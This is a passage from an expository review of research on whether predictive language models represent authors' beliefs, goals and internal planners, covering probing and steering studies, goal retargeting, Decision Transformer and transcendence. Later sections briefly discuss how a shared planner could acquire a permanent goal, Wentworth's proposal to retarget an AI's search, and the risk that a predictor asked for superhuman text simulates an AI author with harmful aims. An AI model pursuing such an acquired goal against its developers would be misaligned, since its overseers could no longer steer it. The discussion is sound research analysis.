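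The skill estimate was easiest to read from the last layer, and the positions of the pieces from layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the position and a range of possible moves while it estimates the player's skill, and that the estimate then affects which move it selects.

### Estimates of a hidden state

Nobody can calculate the exact probability of each aim a real author might have, given the text so far, but the correct probabilities are known for a simple artificial source, such as the two-state machine described earlier. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of sources with three to five hidden states and looked for these probabilities in the activations. They call the probabilities a belief state, meaning an ideal observer's estimate of the source's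 hidden state, not a belief held by the source.

Each estimate gives a probability for each of the three hidden states. These add up to 1, so the estimate can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one of the sources, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the 64 activations in the network's last layer to the triangle, and the resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. To check that fitting a map wouldn't produce this pattern from any data, they fitted another one with the activations paired with the wrong points. It put everything near the centre of the triangle.

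Another source repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Even when the position in this cycle is known, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first one was. A predictor must still keep track of the first bit to predict the third. The two possible first bits therefore lead to different belief states but the same next-bit prediction. Distances between the networks' activations, taken across all layers, matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31).

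Shai and colleagues didn't change the activations, so they showed only that a probe can read the belief state. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did change them in *Beliefs in Feedback*, using small transformers trained on the output of two simple machines that react to each other. The networks kept a separate estimate for each machine. Replacing one machine's estimate with an estimate from a different sequence closed about 98 percent of the gap between the network's predictions and the ideal predictions for the new estimate. The method didn't work for every pair of machines they tried.

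Separate estimates also need fewer numbers than a full joint estimate: 24 instead of 728 for three machines that pass signals round a ring. The networks' activations fitted the separate version. But if the researchers hid one machine's output, an ideal predictor could no longer keep separate estimates. The same problem may arise with ordinary text, which leaves out most of what people see and do. The "agents" here are machines without goals, and Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents reacting to each other. Finding separate estimates in a network therefore doesn't show that agents produced the data.

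Large language models form similar estimates for sources that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers inserted a different belief state at the last ten letters, the models' predictions moved towards the predictions that state implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

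A model could also predict these sources fairly well from only the last few letters. On four representative sources, one of the models did about as well as a rule using the last 4 to 11 letters. But Balcells and colleagues found that for most sources, the activations held more information about the belief state than such short-range patterns could explain. The next-letter probabilities can be calculated from the belief state, so inserting a new belief state may work only by changing the next prediction. The researchers couldn't establish whether the additional information affects later predictions.

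Shai and colleagues point out that if the people who wrote the training data are treated as separate sources, a language model has to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in. The experiments make it plausible that training on prediction leads networks to do this. They don't show that the inferred state includes beliefs and goals, because an author's mood or dialect would also be a hidden state.

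### What characters in a story believe

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them stories in which a character is mistaken. Researchers give language models similar tests of this ability, which they call theory of mind. One story in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. In the second version, a reader who tracks only the facts will wrongly say that Noor thinks the pitcher contains almond milk.

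Zhu and colleagues gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant, and followed each with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They then trained probes on each attention head to detect whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it. Probes on many heads detected whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance on the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 percent of the time.

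The researchers also steered the activations of Mistral and a second assistant, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, along the directions the probes had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the character's belief.

| Model and change | Character sees the swap | Character doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
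| Mistral, towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column is the most informative, because a model that always named the original milk would be right whenever the character missed the swap but would never get both versions of a story right. Steering nearly doubled the number of pairs that Mistral got right, so it did more than make the model give one answer more often. The number hardly changed for DeepSeek, whose gains on one version were offset by losses on the other. Steering towards the character's belief alone had no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the facts may have outweighed the steering.

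Even Mistral's result could depend on surface cues. The two versions differ only in whether Noor sees the swap, so a model could follow the rule "after 'does not see', name the first thing in the pitcher" without representing what anyone believes. Two of Zhu and colleagues' findings partly answer this objection. First, the directions they found depended mostly on the words for the character's desire and first action, the swap, and whether the character noticed it. Those words are relevant to what the character believes, though a simple rule would use some of them too. Second, the directions carried over to other questions. Steering Mistral along a direction found with the first question raised its accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do next from 30 to 40 percent. A rule for naming milk probably wouldn't help there, but the gain is small.

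Theory-of-mind tests have another weakness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that several earlier studies found models' performance on them to be superficial and fragile. The psychologist Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that language models fail such tests after trivial alterations. High scores on the original stories are therefore hard to interpret. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 got 97 percent of the pairs right on the belief question, but only 40 percent when it had to infer a character's belief from her actions.

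The models' internal representations are similarly fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research in which models' representations of the facts of a story were fairly stable, but their representations of another person's belief shifted with changes to the prompt that should make no difference. The belief representations were more reliable in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions. The overview also notes that a model that correctly names someone's state of mind doesn't always act accordingly. These findings fit Andreas's cautious wording, since a representation can affect the output for one set of prompts and still be too unstable to count as a general model of what people believe.

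The choice of wording even makes it hard to compare base models with assistants. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, gave base models and assistants the same unfinished passages. This could have put the assistants at a disadvantage because they are trained to answer questions, so the researchers also tested 21 instruction-tuned models with questions in each model's usual format. Zhu and colleagues' steering results, like the rabbit couplet, come only from assistants, so they don't show what prediction alone produces.

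### Goals as distinct from beliefs

Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk in both versions of her story. Only what she has seen differs, so the experiment can't show whether the model represents her goal. By Andreas's definitions, a test for goals should keep what a person has observed the same, change what she wants, and check whether the model's predicted actions change to match.

Andreas's own evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of the answers were true. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to answer truthfully, the figure rose to 58 percent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 percent. The stated goal may have caused the improvement, but a professor also knows more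 than most people, and a text that mentions one is likely to be more reliable. The experiment also measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether the model represented a goal internally.

Another of Andreas's examples does involve looking inside a network. In 2017, researchers trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that indicated with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas treats this neuron as a representation of what the reviewer intends to express. But a reviewer's opinion is usually plain from words like "terrible", and holding an opinion is very different from having a goal that explains why someone chooses one action over another.

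The clearest experiment of the required kind used a model designed with separate channels for belief and desire. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes this model, which uses part of someone's route to predict which of 24 places they are heading for. For people going to a class, the researchers replaced the contents of the desire channel with those typical of getting food, while keeping the belief channel and the observed route unchanged. The predictions shifted towards places to eat. This shows that a predictor can use a representation of goals separately from beliefs, but not that a language model would develop one without being designed to.

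Researchers have started to look for goals in language models directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for goal-related information. It also evaluates a model's behaviour against both its actual surroundings and its internal representation of them, because an agent that has a clear goal but misrepresents its surroundings would otherwise look aimless. But the study concerns models that carry out tasks themselves, so it bears only indirectly on whether language models represent the goals of authors whose text they predict.

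The evidence is strongest for skill and identity. In the chess and encyclopedia experiments, models trained only on prediction developed representations that probes could read, and altering those representations changed the output. However, chess records and invented articles are much simpler than ordinary writing. There is also good evidence that some assistants use a representation of what a character believes, but it comes from short, similar stories, and the results can fail to hold when the wording changes. Describing someone's goal in a prompt can change a model's output, and it would be surprising if none of this effect passed through an internal representation of the goal. But none of these experiments isolates such a representation in a language model and shows that changing it alone changes the predicted actions.

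## Using one planner to predict many different agents

A network that represents each author's goal could pass every goal to the same planner, just as a car's navigation system plans a route to any address the driver enters. Or it could store separate habits for each kind of author. This matters for the last step of the argument, because a planner that accepts any author's goal would presumably also work with a goal that belongs to no author.

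### When sharing saves space

Take the 10 by 10 maze again, and suppose that each of K walkers always heads for her own favourite cell by a shortest route. A table for one walker lists her next move from each of the other 99 cells, which takes 198 bits. Alternatively, a predictor can store the maze and a search program once, in 2,180 bits, and then use about 7 bits per walker to name her favourite cell. In general, if one agent's policy takes P bits, the planner S bits and a description of one agent d bits, sharing is shorter when

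S + K · d < K · P, or K > S / (P − d)

Here S/(P − d) is 2,180/191, or about 11.4, so the planner is the shorter option for twelve or more walkers. The planner can also take a walker's beliefs as input. If she hasn't heard about a new wall, the predictor can run the same search on the old map. Recording which wall she doesn't know about takes only about 8 more bits.

Sharing a planner saves fewer bits if some walkers don't take shortest routes. Correcting the planner's prediction in one cell takes about 9 bits, 7 for the cell and 2 for the move, so a table is shorter for a walker who departs from the shortest route in more than 21 cells. If she follows a rule, such as keeping her left hand on the wall, the predictor can store the rule instead, but that is a second program, and it doesn't use a goal. Predicting a population of people who reason in many different ways may take many programs,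 each shared by only a few people.

As with the single maze, gradient descent doesn't reward a network for saving bits. But sharing a planner also lowers log loss, because once a new walker has revealed her favourite cell, the planner can predict her moves from anywhere in the maze, whereas a new table for her starts out empty.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth argues for sharing one planner because planning involves solving smaller planning problems. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to Sacramento, and a planner that accepts any destination can be reused for that leg. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search, replied that the post had substantially changed his mind. But he thought the point about reuse applied only to networks that can run the same part repeatedly, which excludes ordinary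 transformers. He also still rejected the idea that training favours short programs. If it did, he would expect developers to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops dramatically after about a factor of two.

### Networks that predict many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called the ToMnet to predict agents moving around small grids. One part summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes. Another combines this summary with the agent's moves so far in the current episode to estimate its present state of mind. A third part uses the summary and the estimate to predict what the agent will do next.

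In one experiment, each agent had its own preferences among four objects on a grid and used a standard planning algorithm to find the best route. The ToMnet watched an agent on one grid and predicted its next move and final object on another. When it could use only two numbers to summarize each agent, it gave similar numbers to agents that preferred the same object. It did this even when trained only to predict the next move, so it had learned to infer goals without being given them.

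The researchers then made movement expensive for a fifth of the agents, which therefore usually took the nearest object. A single earlier episode was often enough for the ToMnet to adjust its predictions. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek that object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction leaned towards the nearest object on the new grid.

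Another experiment used three kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. Some couldn't see the grid, some saw their surroundings but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 of these agents, the ToMnet could tell the three kinds apart among 120 new ones. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a division the researchers hadn't known about. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the network implicitly learned that agents can act on false beliefs, for example when objects swap places out of an agent's sight.

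ToMnet shows that one network can take a description of an agent as an input. It doesn't show that the network contains a planner, and Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't test whether it plans. They wanted fast predictions, so they trained it to infer an agent's character and state of mind directly, without inverse planning. It predicts both wall-followers and goal-seekers, so it can hardly rely on a planner alone. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same three-part design to predict teammates.

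Chess models let researchers change one property of an agent and see how the network responds. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that predicts the moves of human players at many skill levels. The player's skill affects which features of the position the network attends to. The later Maia-3 also takes the player's rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights. At each rating, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed.

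As the rating rose, the average position of the heads that mattered for knight forks moved 0.88 layers deeper in this eight-layer network. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while deeper heads became more important. The network therefore seems to use some of the same components for weak and strong players, and additional components for strong ones. The additional components do not necessarily perform a longer search, since the shift also occurred for blunders and quiet moves, and the extra shift for puzzle solutions was not clearly larger for mate in three than for mate in one.

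### Changing the goal inside a network

If a network's goal is an input that can be swapped for another, changing only that input should make the network go somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

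Eleven of the network's channels, or grids of activations, track the position of the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones from another maze sometimes changed the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze.

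The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and none worked as well as moving the cheese itself. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. Its goal was therefore partly an input they could change and partly a preference for the corner from training. Because this network learned to act rather than predict, it shows only that a trained network can have a target that can be moved.

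Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, ran a similar test on the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their prompts asked the model to write programs that perform two to four operations in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next operation shortly before the model starts to write it. When they copied this output from the model writing a Python program to the model writing a C++ program, it usually began to write the Python program's next operation in C++. This worked 96 percent of the time when they copied from the indentation at the start of the line, though the model that judged the results also gave credit for partial versions of the operation.

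The same representation therefore led to different tokens in different contexts, as expected of an exchangeable goal. When the researchers hid the description of the next operation from every head in layer 20 and above except the 122, the model could still write the operation in most cases. But the model doesn't depend on that one set of heads. Hiding the description from only the 122 made little difference, and performance dropped sharply only when the researchers hid it from a broader set of 250.

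Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works on what remains, rather than carrying its goal from token to token. If so, the goal lasts only as long as the text that states it. Changing what the attention heads read from the task halfway through an operation could redirect the model to a different one.

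This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses shared, goal-conditioned machinery, but it doesn't show that the model has a shared planner. A palindrome check can be written from a known routine, without comparing courses of action, and models of this size didn't reliably overcome unexpected obstacles. The model had also been trained to follow instructions, so its goal heads may not come from training on prediction alone.

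Other work has found signs of plans in language models' activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the best probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move in a navigation task correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. For the next five moves together, the figures were 7 percent and 0.1 percent. Finding a plan in a model's activations doesn't show that the same mechanism would produce plans for a different goal.

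### Retargeting the search

A planner that accepts any author's goal has no goal of its own, but it is most of what a goal-pursuing system needs. In the maze, a permanent destination would add only 7 bits to the planner. Reinforcement learning could supply one by changing whatever provides the planner's input, and a prompt could supply one for the length of a conversation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could reuse its machinery for modelling optimizers, and this example makes their suggestion more concrete. However, training on log loss works against a permanent destination, because a planner with one fixed goal would predict most authors badly.

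Wentworth wants to make AI safer by replacing its goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that an AI contains a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something its developers would like it to aim at, such as what the user intends. With good enough tools for reading networks, the developers could find both and make that concept the search's goal. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, for which he thinks a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

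Some readers doubted that a search can be separated from its goal so easily. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it has at any one time. The engine could keep its search, but its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win wouldn't help, nor would its table of solved endgames. Wentworth had argued in reply to another commenter that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance to estimate how far any cell is from any destination.

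Both may be right about different systems. Stockfish has the single goal of winning, so shortcuts tied to winning don't hurt its play. A predictor of many authors has to model many different goals, so shortcuts that work for all of them are more useful. If such a predictor plans at all, its planner may therefore be easier to retarget than the planner in a system trained to win a single game.

### Asking a predictor for success

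Researchers have built agents by giving a predictor a goal. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict actions from past states, past actions and the total reward still to come. To use it as an agent, they specified the total reward they wanted and carried out the actions it predicted. On Atari games and other tasks, it matched or beat the leading methods for learning from recorded play.

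Such a model predicts what agents who got a certain return did next. Even if its predictions are perfect, the predicted action may differ from the one that would now lead to that return. Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe two reasons for this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, and neither goes away with a larger model or more data of the same kind.

One error is the auto-suggestive delusion, which Ortega and colleagues analysed in 2021. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share will rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A predictor is trained on records of her trades and profits, which don't include the information she based her trades on. It correctly gives buying and selling even odds, and predicts that either will be followed by a profit. If a program then picks "buy" at random from these odds, the predictor will again predict a profit, although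 the true chance is only one half. The system treats its own random choice as evidence that the share will rise, as though the expert had made it. A language model may make the same mistake when it guesses the author of a research paper and then writes as if the guess were a fact.

The other problem is predictor-policy incoherence, where the model chooses an action that would suit somebody else's later moves. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half of the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win with probability 1/4, because they need two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win with probability 1/2. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a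 heart.

A predictor asked to continue a winning game will start with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because if it started with a diamond, it would be certain to choose the two more diamonds it needs to win. It favors the heart because the random players would often fail to choose those two diamonds.

Retraining the predictor on its own winning games corrects this gradually, because those games show how it plays after a diamond. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

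| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in games with finitely many states, actions and moves if the original predictor gives every action a nonzero probability.

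Their experiments gave less clear results. In one, a small transformer was trained on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches, five of which had a new secret setting in every game. Because the experts knew the settings, the network greatly overestimated the chance that its own attempts had succeeded. Retraining on those attempts, with the failures marked, reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. But the network's accuracy in finding the right code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, since correcting its overconfidence gives it little information about the code.

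The other experiment used noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, two rounds of retraining raised the network's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after one round and then rose to 4.63. The rise is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence eventually disappears.

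Predicting agents with a goal is therefore a different task from planning well for that goal. A predictor of the random card players should predict that most winners start with a heart, and log loss would penalize it for predicting a diamond. Even if a network learns one planner for many authors, training on their text fits that planner to the moves they would make later, including the bad ones.

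Asking for a better player can fix the problem in the card game if the data include identifiable experts who always choose three diamonds, but it makes the trader's problem worse. If the trader is right 60 percent of the time, the predictor assigns a 60 percent probability to a profit after making its own random choice. If she is always right, that probability rises to 100 percent, although the predictor's true chance of a profit is still one half.

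## Predicting agents more capable than any author in the training data

A user can ask a predictor to play like someone better than every player in its training data. A network can predict ordinary players from stored patterns in their play, but it has no such patterns for a player stronger than all of them. If its moves are still good, it must have found them in some other way. It may have planned them itself, which would support steps 3 and 4 of the argument. But it could also have averaged out individual players' mistakes, combined what different players know, or extended a trend in skill beyond the best player.

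Being better than the authors at what they do is different from being better at predicting them. Log loss keeps rewarding better predictions past human level, as the list of primes shows. But a perfect predictor of weak chess players would still give high probabilities to weak moves.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three judges each pick the right one of two options 60 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

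0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, and with 101 such judges it would be right about 98 percent of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

A predictor trained on the judges' answers learns how often they chose each option. If two of the three chose the right option, the predictor gives it a probability of 2/3. Drawing answers from these probabilities is like asking a judge at random, so the answers are right only 60 percent of the time. Always picking the most probable answer gives the majority vote.

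In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this idea to explain how a model can earn a higher average reward than the best of the experts whose behaviour it learned to predict. They call this transcendence and prove that it can't happen if every expert is equally likely to have produced each example and a program samples directly from an ideal predictor's probabilities. The model's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them.

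Lowering the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, can change this. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the network's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. A single expert is enough for transcendence if she plays the best move some of the time and otherwise moves at random, because the best move is then more common than any particular mistake.

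To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of Lichess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. The networks never saw the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass that rating.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

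Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its training games were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than weaker players did. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does.

Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the network has to estimate the vote from what players did in similar positions. It has to do this to predict the players anyway, so the higher rating doesn't require any additional planning. The gain also comes from the sampling program. The network's own probabilities still describe weak players, and making them sharper would increase its log loss. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

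### Pooling what different authors know

Voting doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do better than any one author if the people who write about a topic tend to understand it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a lawyer and a cryptographer. Suppose each correctly answers 90 percent of the questions in their own field and 50 percent of those in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 70 percent.

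If each of them writes 80 percent of the text about their own field, a predictor will be right with probability

0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82

in both fields, even at a temperature of 1. If they write equally often about both, it scores 70 percent, and if each writes mostly about the other's field, it scores only 58. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply here because the authors are no longer equally likely to write about every question.

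Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform every author in its training data. They invented facts about fictional people and places, divided the facts into 5,000 topics, and trained a GPT-2 model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about them. Even when each expert was right about only 1 percent of the facts, the model's accuracy became nearly perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

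In this case, at least one expert knows the answer to each question. Combining facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them can answer is harder. For example, one expert might know who designed a bridge and another might know where that person was born, but neither knows where the bridge's designer was born. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on single facts, and on 80,000 combined facts, each known to a single expert, so that it could learn the form of the question. The model then answered 34 percent of the questions that required two experts correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, although it knew nearly all the single facts. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised its score to 37 percent.

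When the model could write down the intermediate answer, such as the designer's name, it got over 60 percent right. Each step then required only a fact that some expert knew. This fits the earlier results on depth, where models could follow much longer chains if they wrote out the steps.

Pooled knowledge could make a planner more capable, although combining two facts isn't itself planning. If a network used one planner for many authors and gave it both the lawyer's and the cryptographer's knowledge, the planner might find plans that neither would think of. But ordinary prediction doesn't reward this, because to predict the lawyer's writing, a network has to model her as ignorant of cryptography. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which would presumably include finding a method that no author knows even in part.

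### Extending the scale of skill

A network that has learned how play changes from weak to strong players might be able to extend the trend to players stronger than any in its training data. Suppose two networks have the same log loss at every rating up to 2500, the highest in the training data. One has stored the habits of players at each level, and the other runs a search that goes deeper as the rating rises. They could behave very differently if a user asked for a rating of 3500. If a network played much better at that setting than at 2500, that would be good evidence that it runs a search.

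Within the range of human players, the scale works. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that raising the rating input of Maia-2 generally improves its moves, and that many positions change from a typical beginner's mistake to the best move. Maia-3's design even provides a value for players who don't exist. As Litman describes it, the network represents a rating as a mixture of two learned vectors,

γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, where γ = (5000 − rating)/5000

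so a rating of 700 is 86 percent "weak", a rating of 2500 is half of each, and a rating of 4000 would be 20 percent "weak". But Litman's experiments went only up to 2500, which is inside the range of the training data. They don't show whether the mixture for 4000 would produce stronger play or nonsense.

Karvonen increased a chess network's internal estimate of skill, which raised its score against the weakest level of Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Karvonen notes that the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already better than the network, so there was little room for improvement. Against an opponent rated about 1300, these scores correspond to ratings of very roughly 1440 and 1470 under the usual Elo formula. Increasing the estimate too much made the network output illegal moves and random characters.

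The same push had a much larger effect when the games began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7 percent to 43.2 percent. A probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as played by weak players. Karvonen attributes this to the network continuing the games as weak players would, and thinks the push restored ability it already had. The result shows that a predictor can play below its best, but not that it can outplay the players in its data.

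Another way to ask a model for more capable behaviour is to specify a result. Decision Transformer, for example, predicts actions from the total reward still to come, called the return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse what such models learn given unlimited data. The models' predictions then follow the formula for prediction given success, with a particular return in place of a win. If nobody in the data got that return, the formula divides zero by zero. The data then don't determine an answer, and the model's output depends on how the network generalizes.

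Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can fall short of the return it is asked for:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here H is the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point. The chance that a step turns out differently than expected is at most ε, and from every starting point, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs earn exactly the requested return. The program must also subtract the points already earned from the request after each step. With 10 steps, an ε of 0.001 and an α of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only one run in a thousand earns the requested return, the bound is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the task is worth at most 10. If no runs earn it, the theorem doesn't apply.

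They also argue that such models generally can't join the best parts of different records. Suppose one group of hikers always takes one hour to reach a bridge and two hours to get home from it, while another group takes two hours to reach the bridge and one hour to get home. A planner who knows all four paths can combine the two fast ones and get home in two hours. A model asked for a three-hour walk will reproduce one group's walk or the other's. No recorded walk takes two hours, so the formula gives no answer for a two-hour request.

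They found similar problems in experiments with real networks. In one, the data came from a point moving randomly around a plane. The goal was a region in the centre, surrounded by a ring that subtracted points, so hardly any run ended with a positive total. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total. They did well when points increased gradually towards the goal, because ordinary runs then contained information about where it was. On data from a simulated ant in a maze, methods that plan by combining individual steps were clearly better. Return-conditioned models did well on a pen-handling task, where the data came from human demonstrations that were already good.

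Networks can sometimes generalize between returns, so these results don't rule out extrapolation, but they do show that asking for a higher return doesn't reliably produce one. The evidence is stronger for extrapolating to larger problems than to skill beyond the author's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that a network trained to imitate an algorithm can handle problems far larger than the algorithm could in practice. This can work if the same rule applies at every size, though the standard transformers trained on block-stacking became much less reliable on longer sequences.

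### Who would plausibly have written the text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a reason to expect that a good predictor won't exceed real authors even if it could. If a user prompts it with the title of a brilliant paper, the prompt is evidence only that a text with this title exists. The predictor must still infer who probably wrote the text, and most people who claim to have a brilliant solution don't have one.

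Suppose 10,000 pages promise a full solution to some hard problem and ten of them deliver it. Given only the promise, the predictor should expect a real solution with a probability of 0.1 percent. If the name of a respected institute appears 50 times as often on pages that deliver as on pages that don't, adding the name raises the probability to

(10 · 50) / (10 · 50 + 9,990) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 percent. If nobody alive could solve the problem, the starting probability is close to zero. The predictor should then mostly expect a mistake, a hoax or a work of fiction, however well it could solve the problem itself.

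The paper's example used a version of GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution. When the researchers added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming that the report presented one. The addition made the model more likely to claim a solution, but that doesn't mean it had one. Developers had also trained this model further with human feedback, so it wasn't a pure predictor.

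Authors in 2050 could know more than today's, but a predictor asked for a text from 2050 may treat the date as false because its training data contain no texts from the future. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present even when they gave it a future date. An earlier version often judged news articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it sometimes accepted the same article again when the date was 2100. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and think that training a model on texts in date order, or with reliable dates attached, could teach it to predict the future.

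A plausible author could also be an AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. A predictor could therefore exceed every human author by predicting an AI that does. The paper treats this as a danger because the predicted AI might have harmful aims. One of its proposals is to ask only for what the model can do, since asking for more makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result.

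This expectation makes failures hard to interpret. If a model doesn't produce superhuman text, it may lack the ability, or it may be correctly predicting someone who lacks it. Karvonen's games with random openings seem to be an example of correct prediction, at a much lower level of skill. Sampling at a low temperature wouldn't help, because the most likely text from a mediocre author is still mediocre.

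### The mathematical results of 2026

Some models have produced mathematics that no author in their training data had. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that each solve, or make substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. It also mentions that an AI disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google have reported advances too. OpenAI published more mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

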